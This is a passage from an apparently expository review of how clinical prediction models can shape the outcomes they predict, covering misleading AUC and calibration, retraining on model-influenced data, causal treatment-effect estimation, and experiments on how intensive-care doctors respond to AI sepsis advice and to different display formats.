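These hidden mistakes can also distort evaluations of newer tests. Researchers may evaluate a new test without showing its results to the treating doctors, who rely on an older one. If the older test wrongly indicates a poor outcome, the doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies. The researchers then count the new test as right if it made the same mistake and wrong if it correctly predicted recovery. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which measures the brain's response to nerve stimulation.

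Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, investigated how many deaths might involve such a mistake. They studied 1,431 patients at one US centre who had died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. A small group drawn from 38 experts reviewed each case, and each member independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. At a threshold of 5%, these shares fell to 31.0% and about 5%.

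The experts knew that the patients had died, and their estimates cannot establish how many would have recovered. But the disagreement is a problem for anyone who trains a model on such records and treats every death as inevitable.

Some evidence points the other way. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* describes a hospital protocol under which doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days before withdrawing treatment. Some patients stayed on treatment despite poor findings, and none had an unexpected late recovery. This suggests that a slow protocol with several kinds of test leads to few such mistakes, although the patients who stayed on treatment may have differed from the rest. Doctors often withdraw treatment sooner, however. In Elmer and colleagues' data, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac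 arrest, and a quarter within 37. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review covering severe brain injuries more widely, cites professional advice to wait at least 72 hours.

### A readmission warning that prompts prevention

Fybish and Susnjak use hospital readmission as an example of a self-defeating prediction. A model predicts that a patient about to go home will probably be back soon, so staff arrange extra follow-up. The patient stays well as a result, which makes the prediction look like a false alarm.

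An invented hospital has two equally large groups of patients. At first nobody gets follow-up, and 20% of the low-risk group and 60% of the high-risk group are readmitted. The hospital then deploys a model that has learned these figures, and staff offer follow-up to everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Follow-up lowers a high-risk patient's readmission risk to 20%, but staff reach only 90% of the group. Readmissions in the high-risk group therefore fall from the predicted 60% to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%, and overall readmissions fall from 40% to 22%.

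### A model that harms patients and scores well

A common check on a deployed model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of true cases the model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This ability to rank patients is called discrimination.

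*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can keep or improve its AUC while its use harms patients. In a hypothetical example, a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy near the end of life for patients with the longest predicted survival, to spare the others needless side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They now die sooner, which makes the model's ranking look better.

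In a hypothetical hospital, two groups of 100 patients all receive a treatment, and 40% of the first group and 70% of the second survive. A model learns these rates. The hospital then withholds treatment from new patients in the first group because their predicted survival is below 50%, and survival in that group falls to 10%. Overall survival drops from 55% to 40%.

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the higher-ranked group and the share of deaths that come from the lower-ranked group. Before deployment these shares are 70/110 and 60/90, which gives an AUC of about 0.65. After deployment they are 70/80 and 90/120, and the AUC is about 0.81. The model looks much better because 30 more patients in the lower-ranked group have died.

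The theorem assumes that patients differ in one recorded feature with two values, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat exactly those patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so the proof itself assumes full adherence. In the invented example, if doctors withheld treatment from only half of the first group, overall survival would be 47.5% and the AUC about 0.73. Under the theorem's conditions, the AUC cannot fall if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group. This is true however accurate the model was before deployment.

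Whether a higher AUC is good news depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Patients who receive treatment after deployment | Before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to have a good outcome | No one treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those most likely to have a good outcome | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those at highest risk of a bad outcome | No one treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
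| Those at highest risk of a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |

The readmission model belongs in the third row. Follow-up has made the two groups almost equally likely to return, so the model's AUC falls from about 0.71 to 0.53, close to guessing. The model had nearly halved readmissions, but a hospital that judged it by its AUC would switch it off.

In simulated populations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, including cases in which the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. So the problem does not require extreme treatment effects, but the simulations do not measure how often it happens in hospitals.

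### Calibration before and after deployment

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, for example if 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive. The second result in van Amsterdam and colleagues' paper concerns a model that is perfectly calibrated on historical data and that doctors use to decide which patients to treat. It stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment has not changed or the treatment has no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed no group's outcomes.

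Both invented models fail the second check. The survival model predicts 40% for patients of whom 10% now survive, and the readmission model predicts 60% for patients of whom 24% now return. In these examples, the gap between prediction and observation equals the change in outcomes, so its direction shows that the first model did harm and the second did good. In a real hospital, the gap also includes the effects of new drugs, different staff and anything else that changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that such changes can distort comparisons of outcomes before and after deployment.

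"Changed nothing" also refers to averages. Suppose a hospital withdraws a treatment from 100 patients with a predicted survival of 40%. Survival falls by 20 percentage points for 50 of them and rises by 20 points for the other 50, whom the treatment was harming. Average survival is unchanged, so the model remains perfectly calibrated, even though withdrawing the treatment harmed half the patients.

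### Retraining on outcomes that the model has shaped

Hospitals change, so developers retrain their models on new data, but those data include the effects of the old model. If the readmission model's developer retrains it on the latest records, it predicts that high-risk patients have a 24% chance of returning. Because that is below the 50% threshold, staff stop offering follow-up, and readmissions in the group go back up to 60%. The next round of retraining restores the warning, and the one after that removes it again. Fybish and Susnjak list this kind of oscillation among the risks of performative models.

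The survival model, by contrast, stops changing after one retraining. Retraining lowers the first group's predicted survival from 40% to 10%, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and the group's survival rate stays at 10%. The retrained model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.81. It is also performatively stable, which means that retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model again. Those data contain no evidence that the untreated patients could have done better.

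Boeken and colleagues call the distortion performative bias and define it as the difference between the risk observed while a system is in use and the risk under the baseline policy, in which nobody sees its predictions. They prove that nobody can calculate the risk in one setting from records of features and outcomes in the other without further information or assumptions. For example, if 24% of the patients a system labels high-risk are readmitted, follow-up might have lowered their risk, or their risk might never have been high.

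Their correction also uses records of what people did. In the readmission example it has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts readmission from the patient's features and whether the patient had follow-up. For the high-risk group it gives 20% with follow-up and 60% without.
2. For a sample of patients, ask staff before they see the prediction whether they would arrange follow-up. Give each patient the estimated risk for the action that staff intended.
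3. Fit a second model that predicts these estimated risks from the patient's features alone.

If staff would not have arranged follow-up for anyone on their own, the corrected risk for the high-risk group is 60%, and the warning stays in place. If they would have followed up a quarter of the group on their own, the corrected risk is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%.

In their own simulation, Boeken and colleagues estimated that deploying a model would cut the rate of a bad outcome by 47 percentage points and that naive retraining would then raise it by the same amount. Their correction recovered the original risk. The method's main practical advantage is that they could make these estimates before each deployment. To forecast the effect of a system not yet in use, researchers can show one doctor the prediction and record what that doctor would prescribe, while a second doctor who has not seen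 it treats the patient.

The correction depends on the 10% of high-risk patients who had no follow-up. If staff had reached everyone, there would be no records for estimating the 60%. And if staff missed some patients because they were too ill to answer the phone, those patients' readmission rate would overstate the risk for the whole high-risk group. Boeken and colleagues require researchers to measure anything that influences both the action and the outcome, which they concede can be restrictive.

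A hospital could instead hide the predictions for a randomly chosen group and observe the baseline risk directly. Fybish and Susnjak point out that this is ethically problematic because these patients may miss preventive care. In the invented hospital, every 100 high-risk patients in such a group would have 36 extra readmissions.

### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

Even a corrected baseline prediction is enough only for a simple alarm. Boeken and colleagues prove that it is the best prediction to show if doctors act whenever it exceeds the patient's risk after treatment, but this rule requires knowing the risk after treatment. A consequence model predicts the risk both with and without treatment, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this type for improving treatment decisions. For the first group in the survival example, it would predict 40% survival with treatment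 and 10% without, so treatment would not appear futile.

But the hospital could not have learned the 10% from its own records, because every patient in them had received treatment. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 studies of disease prediction and sets out what a consequence model needs. The records must track each patient's condition, treatments and outcomes over time. They must also satisfy an overlap condition, which means that each kind of patient had some chance of receiving every treatment being compared. A strict protocol can violate this condition by prescribing the same treatment for everyone above a certain laboratory value.

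A further condition, exchangeability, requires that patients with the same recorded history who received different treatments do not otherwise differ in ways that affect the outcome. It fails when doctors choose treatments based on severity that the records do not capture. Suppose a drug raises survival from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, and doctors give it to 20 of 100 mild cases and 80 of 100 severe ones.

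| | Received the drug | Survived | Did not receive it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Severe | 80 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points for every kind of patient, but overall survival is 20 points lower among those who received it. A model with data on each patient's severity can compare treated and untreated patients of equal severity and recover the true effect. If doctors judged severity partly from how the patient looked and did not record it, the model could not make this comparison, and more records would make its wrong answer more precise.

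### Treatment over time

When patients are treated repeatedly, recording severity is not enough to estimate the effect of each treatment. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a patient with sepsis receives fluid, which improves the patient's blood pressure, which then influences whether doctors give a vasopressor. To estimate the vasopressor's effect, a developer must account for blood pressure, because patients with low pressure are sicker and more likely to receive the drug. But the fluid helps by raising blood pressure, so comparing patients with the same later blood pressure hides the fluid's benefit.

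The g-formula, a method from epidemiology, deals with this by simulating the steps in order. For two treatments $a_0$ and $a_1$ with a blood pressure reading $l$ between them, and patients who start out alike, the expected outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{a_0,a_1}] = \sum_{l} P(l \mid a_0)\;\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_0, l, a_1].$$

Suppose blood pressure has a 70% chance of recovering with fluid and a 40% chance without it. With no vasopressor afterwards, 90% of patients survive if their pressure recovers and 50% if it does not, whether or not they had fluid. Survival is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% with fluid and 66% without it. Comparing patients with the same later blood pressure would suggest that fluid has no effect on survival.

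This method is less reliable for long treatment courses because each simulated state is the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. An alternative is to weight recorded patients by how unlikely their treatments were, much as the AI Clinician's developers did, but fewer patients match the plan with each added step. If doctors choose the planned dose half the time in each of 18 four-hour windows, and each choice is independent of the others, about one patient in 262,000 receives the whole plan, whereas the AI Clinician's training data covered only 17,083 admissions.

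The timing of measurements can also bias a model. Staff monitor sicker patients more closely, so records contain more readings from bad periods than from good ones. Some methods correct for this by giving less weight to readings from times when staff were likely to measure, but this works only if those times can be predicted from the records.

Much recent work uses neural networks to handle long, complicated patient histories. One popular approach trains a network to summarise a patient's history in a way that predicts the outcome but reveals little about which treatment doctors chose. Feng and colleagues report that in a large comparison published in 2024, this extra step did not reliably improve predictions several steps ahead, and ordinary training sometimes did better. The step also does not remove the effect of severity that nobody recorded. Feng and colleagues conclude that the field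 describes and predicts well but is comparatively weak at estimating what would have happened under other treatments, and that many studies still test their models on synthetic or partly synthetic data.

### What requires an experiment or an assumption

A developer can detect poor overlap from the records by counting how often similar patients received each treatment. The developer cannot confirm exchangeability this way, because the evidence against it would be in the information the records lack. A consequence model can therefore predict the recorded outcomes very accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened under the treatments doctors did not choose.

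Random assignment removes the need for this assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest randomising treatment, or encouragement to use it, among patients for whom either option is reasonable, and checking the model's predictions against the results. This tests the model only for patients who are eligible for the trial. They also suggest natural experiments, such as a new protocol that reaches some hospitals before others, but these require other assumptions, for example that the hospitals would otherwise have followed similar trends.

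A trial is hardly possible for some questions. To check a poor prognosis after cardiac arrest, doctors would have to keep treating patients whom they expect to survive, at best, with severe brain damage. Mertens and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with doctors' duties to those patients. Elmer and colleagues used expert opinion because they could no longer observe the outcome they wanted to know.

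Randomising treatments also measures something different from randomising access to the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test of a deployed model is a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to it. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients includes the effects of everything caregivers do with the predictions, so it measures the model's benefit in use. If the trial showed no benefit, it might still be unclear whether the predictions were wrong or caregivers had ignored them.

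### Why a consequence model still needs a response model

A perfect consequence model gives the outcome of each action but not the probability that the user will take it. If advice affects the patient only through the user's action, the expected outcome of showing advice $z$ in situation $s$ is

$$\sum_a P(a \mid s, z)\;\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, a],$$

and only the second factor comes from the consequence model. Boeken and colleagues' correction has the same structure, which is why they need to know what staff would do with and without the prediction.

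Take the group of patients in the survival example who have a 40% chance with treatment and a 10% chance without it. One screen tells doctors only that predicted survival is 40%. Another shows both figures. Suppose half of the doctors who see the first screen give the treatment, because the others consider the case hopeless, while 90% of those who see the second screen do. Survival is then 25% with the first screen and 37% with the second. Both screens are accurate and could come from the same consequence model, which could not have predicted the difference. (Experiments described below test how clinicians respond to predicted outcomes shown in place of a recommendation, and field studies measure what hospital alerts achieve.)

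As with the clinician in Della Penna's example, the sum can be wrong if the doctors who reject the advice have noticed something the records omit. Unrecorded severity can therefore cause errors twice, first when the developer estimates treatment effects from old records and again when a doctor uses the same kind of information to decide whether to follow the advice.

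## Experiments with clinicians

To fit a response model for clinicians, researchers have to show them advice and record what they do. Most of the experiments below concern sepsis, and several use advice from the AI Clinician or invented advice in its style. The researchers measure how much the advice changes a decision and, in more recent work, whether experts consider the new decision better. They cannot measure the effect on survival, because the participants treat a mannequin or patients from old records.

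### How far advice moves a dose

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe exact doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer screen. Every doctor worked under four conditions: with no help, with the doses other doctors had prescribed, with a dose suggested by an AI, and with that dose plus an explanation listing the measurements that had counted most towards it. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, which let the researchers compare their prescriptions.

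Fluid doses differed from the unaided doses by 90 ml an hour on average when the AI's suggestion was on screen, and by 85 ml an hour when the explanation was added. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in both conditions. Other doctors' doses had a somewhat smaller effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

These figures don't distinguish a higher dose from a lower one, so they show that advice changed prescriptions but not whether doctors moved towards the suggested dose. There is no agreed right dose for such patients, so the figures also cannot show whether the changes were improvements.

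Advice also affected how much prescriptions varied between doctors. They varied more when the suggested dose was higher than what unaided doctors gave, and less when it was lower. A hospital that installs a dosing tool to make prescribing more uniform could therefore make it less uniform for patients for whom the tool suggests higher doses than doctors would usually give.

Doctors' attitudes to AI before the experiment did not predict how close their doses came to the tool's suggestions, and neither did their opinions of its explanations. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor basis for estimating a model of how doctors respond to the tool's advice.

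### Clinicians who take part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 clinicians from one US hospital system thought aloud while treating four patients from real records. They had no advice for the first patient. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a rebuilt AI Clinician, with more supporting information each time. The researchers chose moments when the system's recommendations differed from common practice.

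Participants made the same choice as the system about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation, and 33% of the time when they did not. The transcripts show that the advice influenced decisions more than this small difference suggests. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated, for example by accepting the advice on vasopressors and rejecting it on fluid, or by giving fluid now and postponing the vasopressor for a couple of hours. Seven others ignored the system throughout, three either accepted a recommendation whole or dismissed it, and two took at least part of it every time.

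The researchers also compared participants' choices with what most senior doctors did without advice. Participants departed from that majority choice in 36 of the decisions made with advice, but they chose exactly what the system recommended in only 6 of those 36. Many of the other 30 may reflect participants' own habits, since 37% of the choices made without advice also departed from the majority. With advice the share was 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transcripts are better evidence against the mixture model from the theory section, in which a user either follows a recommendation or acts from habit, because that model doesn't allow a user to accept half of a recommendation.

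Some of the resistance came from how the developers had divided up the doses. One of the fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants also said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or how the circulation responds to raising the patient's legs. The system had no access to this information, and the participants didn't have it in the experiment either.

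The study is too small for its percentages to be very reliable, and because everyone saw the displays in the same order, growing familiarity may explain some of the differences between displays. Its most useful observation is that people adopt some parts of a piece of advice and leave others.

### Unsafe recommendations in a simulation suite

One way to test whether clinicians catch an advisor's mistakes is to introduce mistakes deliberately. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, did this with 38 intensive-care physicians in a hospital simulation suite, a mock treatment room with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing a recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they involved a sudden large overdose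 or underdose. An independent panel of specialists had checked the scenarios.

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. They either stopped an unsafe recommendation or referred it to a senior colleague 92% of the time. The nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians held firm. The other two, both junior, had decided to stop the recommendation but then let it through.

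A third of the recommendations in this experiment were unsafe, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Suppose that only 20 in every 1,000 recommendations on a ward were unsafe. If physicians rejected safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in the experiment, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the physicians' own doses compare with the safe advice they rejected. The rates might also change, because people who rarely see a bad recommendation may stop looking for one.

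Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who can see an AI system's reasons will notice when they are wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), with 19 physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses. The AI screen showed a recommendation and four kinds of explanation. Physicians fixed their gaze on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the study had too few physicians to establish whether this difference was real.

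This is weak evidence against explanations because, as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge, the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Reading them more closely could hardly have exposed the error. The two simulation papers should also not count as independent confirmations. Festor and colleagues report average fixations of 960 and 700, nearly the same as the figures Nagendran and colleagues report, which suggests that both papers draw on the same sessions.

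### What these settings leave out

Researchers can use a written case, or vignette, to present the same patient to dozens of doctors, some with advice and some without. They can't do this on a ward, where each patient receives one course of treatment from one team. A simulation suite adds a physical room, a nurse and some pressure, and lets researchers study dangerous advice without endangering anyone. Both methods are good for comparing displays and finding out whether a type of response, such as negotiation, occurs.

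These experiments are not well suited to predicting how often an effect will occur on a ward. Doctors in them make a single decision about a patient they cannot examine, and they never find out what happened next. On a real ward they can give a little fluid, watch for an hour and change course. Many participants in the simulation suite told Festor and colleagues that they do not normally prescribe hourly doses. They set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drug until the patient reaches it, so in practice the nurse may be the one who responds to dosing advice. A half-hour experiment also cannot show how clinicians respond to recommendations after they have seen hundreds, some right and some wrong.

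Software can be tested on a ward before anyone relies on it. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for an observational study of this kind in four intensive-care units of the British National Health Service (NHS). Its aims include confirming that the software is robust and reliable in operation. Confirming this is necessary, but it does not show how clinicians respond to the software.

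### Imperfect advice for complex patients

The largest of the sepsis experiments is also the most informative, because it measured the quality of decisions as well as their agreement with the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) began with a system simpler than the AI Clinician. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases in old records, sorts them by the treatment they received over the next four hours, and calculates what share of each treatment group died in hospital. It then recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The twelve possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics, which remove fluid) with three about vasopressors (none, one, or several). Some of the death rates are based on few cases.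 If ten of the 100 similar patients received a treatment, one more death among them would raise its estimated death rate by ten percentage points.

The system was scored on the records of 6,928 other patients, using the same family of methods that the AI Clinician's developers used. Survival counted as 15 points and death as minus 15, and the system's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' own. This advantage disappeared in complex cases. The system scored 2.98 points below the doctors among patients with abnormal values in many organ systems, and 1.43 points below among those for whom it rated very different treatments as plausible. Neither deficit was statistically significant on its own, but in both groups the system did significantly worse than it did with other patients. Severity of illness alone did not have this effect.

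Sivaraman and colleagues built their experiment from six complex cases, because those are the ones in which doctors want help. In one, a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia is on a ventilator and already receiving a vasopressor, and her blood pressure has fallen to 80/45. More fluid might raise it, but she has crackles in both lungs, which can mean they already contain too much fluid.

The 228 participants were critical care physicians in the United States, mostly from academic hospitals, and 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Each decided on treatment for four to six of the patients, with 14 to 16 plans to choose from. Some plans were conditional, such as giving fluid, then starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the system's output. A decision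 counted as optimal if the chosen plan had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had one to four such plans.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three displays. They withheld the advice for one randomly chosen case per physician, which gave them 225 unaided decisions for comparison.

| Display | What it contained | Optimal decisions | Optimal if always obeyed |
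|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Treatment | The plan with the lowest predicted mortality | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | Two or three plans with the lowest predicted mortality | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | One to three plans with the highest predicted mortality | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | Patient information only | 47.1% | – |

Doctors did best with the plain recommendation. Their odds of making an optimal decision were about twice as high with it as with Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). The researchers had expected the less prescriptive displays to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them more room to think.

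No display led to significantly better decisions than no advice. The plain recommendation came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69 and a p-value of 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. The study was designed to detect odds ratios of 1.8 or more, so it could have missed a real improvement of this size. A supplementary analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice, and also counted merely good decisions as successes, did find a significant benefit over unaided physicians. However, in the preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full ratings, the plain recommendation's advantage over Options to Avoid only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The safest conclusion is that a plain recommendation beat a list of warnings and probably did no harm.

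### Why accuracy would have misjudged this system

A hospital that relied on the overall score from the records would have approved the system without learning that it performed poorly on complex patients. A hospital that tested it on these six patients alone would have rejected it, because following its recommendations gave optimal treatment 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. Rejecting it would also have been a mistake, or at least premature, because physicians who saw the recommendations did no worse than those who had none. Ranking the displays by accuracy would also have put them in the wrong order, since the warnings score highest if always obeyed but did worst in use.

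The advice's value if obeyed was 31.8%, and its value in use was 56.3%. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that plan in only 26.8% of decisions and overrode it in the other 73.2%. By the formula in the first section, their overrides must have raised the chance of an optimal decision by about 33 percentage points on average, since 0.732 × 33 is roughly the 24.5-point difference between the two values.

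The simplest response model underpredicts the share of optimal decisions here. In 8.0% of decisions, unaided physicians chose the plan that the system would have recommended. An adherence level of about 0.2 accounts for the rise to 26.8% with advice. If physicians had followed their usual habits in the other 80% of decisions, the share of optimal decisions would have been 0.2 × 31.8% + 0.8 × 47.1%, or about 44%. The model therefore predicts that the advice would do slight harm, but the observed share was 56.3%. Sampling error could explain part of the gap. The rest would mean that the recommendation changed physicians' decisions even when they rejected it.

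Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and it resembles the negotiation seen in the 2023 study. They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid along one axis and vasopressors along the other, and looked at plans one step away from the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose these neighbouring plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The fall was statistically significant and the rise was not, but the two shifts differed significantly from each other. Adaptation can also lead to plans that the system could not have recommended. In one case, a previously healthy woman's blood pressure had dropped to 71/53, and physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to make a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. The system's twelve treatments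 did not include conditional plans.

A plausible explanation is that a surprising recommendation makes doctors look at the patient again. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did report second-guessing their plans more often than the others. But only seven people, five of whom had seen the plain recommendation, wrote in their comments that the advice made them think harder about a case.

Physicians could also have reached the best treatment by moving halfway towards bad advice, without recognising that it was bad. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so the system's errors on these patients may simply have been small. If a different system recommended treatment in the wrong direction, such as diuretics for patients who needed fluid, moving halfway towards its advice would make decisions worse. Six patients are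 too few to settle this, and the figures imply that the recommendation was good for only about two of them. The researchers also added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data.

The other displays offered less protection. Options to Consider made physicians more likely to choose the listed plans, whether these were good or poor. When the listed plans were poor, the share of physicians who chose one rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. Options to Avoid mostly warned against treatments that few physicians would have chosen anyway. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, use of that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

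Direct advice was more harmful in *Just Following AI Orders*, where participants decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their unaided decisions showed no racial bias, but prescriptive recommendations from a biased algorithm led both clinicians and non-experts to call the police more often for African Americans. Advice can do more harm when people already decide well. In the sepsis study, fewer than half of the physicians' unaided decisions were optimal, so even flawed advice could improve them.

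### Who is liable for the advice

A plain recommendation may be unfair to the person who has to make the decision, even if it leads to good decisions. Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", which absorb legal responsibility as a heat sink absorbs heat. NHS guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be accountable for it. Yet the professional cannot see how the system reached its recommendation and may not know, for instance, that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Clinicians can check the advice against their own judgement, but this helps only when the two agree. Otherwise, they must either trust something they cannot examine or set it aside.

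The argument depends on details of the law in England and Wales. A patient harmed by faulty advice could in principle sue the developer, but would have to prove a defect in an opaque product. When Lawton and colleagues wrote, software supplied without hardware did not appear to count as a product under the relevant 1987 statute. Suing the clinician for negligence is easier and cheaper. The hospital usually pays, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault. If the clinician seeks a contribution from the developer, the contract may rule it out.

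They expect clinicians to react by refusing to use such systems. This prediction is based on legal reasoning rather than observed behaviour, and none of the experiments above tested it, because participants couldn't be sued over their answers to a vignette. One physician in the 2026 experiment said the AI felt like someone "watching over me judging my decision", which led that physician to think more carefully.

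US regulation similarly depends on whether the professional can examine the advice. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration accepted lists of options but treated a single specific recommendation as a reason to regulate. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026, saying that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions.

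Complex sepsis fits this exception badly, because the experts in the 2026 experiment rated three or more plans as at least somewhat likely to help for every patient. The condition about reviewing the basis for the advice is also hard to meet. Physicians could see on the display that the advice was based on 100 similar patients, but they could not check what made those patients similar, and 23 participants asked for a causal explanation of the advice. The distinction between one recommendation and several looks doubtful as a safety rule anyway, since physicians who saw two or three options did no better than those who saw one.

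### Predicted effects in place of a recommendation

Lawton and colleagues propose that the system predict the outcomes of each treatment instead of recommending one. For a patient with diabetes, it would predict blood test results or the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would discuss the predictions and choose. Lawton and colleagues argue that doctors will more readily accept liability for a decision they understand and control, though they do not claim that this approach removes that liability. They also argue that it gives patients' wishes, which a single recommendation leaves out, a proper place in the discussion.

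In the 2026 experiment, the two displays that left more to the physician, Options to Consider and Options to Avoid, did no better than no advice. This result undermines the general assumption that doctors reason better when a display prescribes less, but the experiment did not test what Lawton and colleagues describe. Each display listed a few plans from one end of a ranking by mortality. Neither showed the predicted effects of every plan side by side or covered outcomes other than death, and the physicians had no patient to talk to. One participant found it frustrating "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", a complaint about receiving several recommendations at once.

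Two studies come closer to the proposal. In the last condition of one, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, participants saw a chart of five treatments ranked by the system's estimate of their value, with colours showing how often doctors had used each one. Several clinicians liked being able to compare outcomes, and one called it the most convincing reason to change a decision. But participants agreed with the system about as often as when they saw a line of text.

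The closest match comes from *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), a think-aloud study that tested seven displays on 25 physicians in specialist training. All seven displays used the same model as the later, larger experiment. In two of them, physicians selected a treatment plan and saw the predicted risk for similar patients who had received it. One showed the risk of dying in hospital, and the other showed the risk of being on vasopressors 12 hours later. Both also showed whether the risk differed significantly from that under other plans, and how often doctors had chosen the plan.

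Some physicians used these predictions as Lawton and colleagues would hope. When they were torn between two plans, a difference in predicted risk helped them choose, and seeing no difference reassured them that either was acceptable. Others got no prediction for the plan they cared about, because the display left out plans that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received. The physicians also disagreed about which outcome mattered. One thought mortality was the only appropriate measure, while another thought mainly about how to get patients off vasopressors. The study had only five or six decisions per display for each patient and no ratings of quality, so it can describe these uses but cannot show whether decisions improved.

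It also gives a reason to think that the options a developer chooses to display are a form of advice, even if the display recommends none of them. All the displays for one patient, a 71-year-old man with heart failure, mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them, while one of the six who saw no AI output considered them.

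None of these studies compared a full table of predicted effects with a plain recommendation based on the same predictions and with no advice, using independent ratings of the decisions. Such a trial would test how the proposal affects decisions, but it would not resolve a problem with the proposal's argument about understanding. The predictions in both 2026 studies are rates of death or later treatment among similar patients who happened to receive each plan, so unrecorded differences in severity can distort them. A physician who sees 12% beside one plan and 20% beside another can weigh the two numbers, but cannot tell from the screen whether the treatment caused the difference.

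## Experiments with members of the public who consult chatbots

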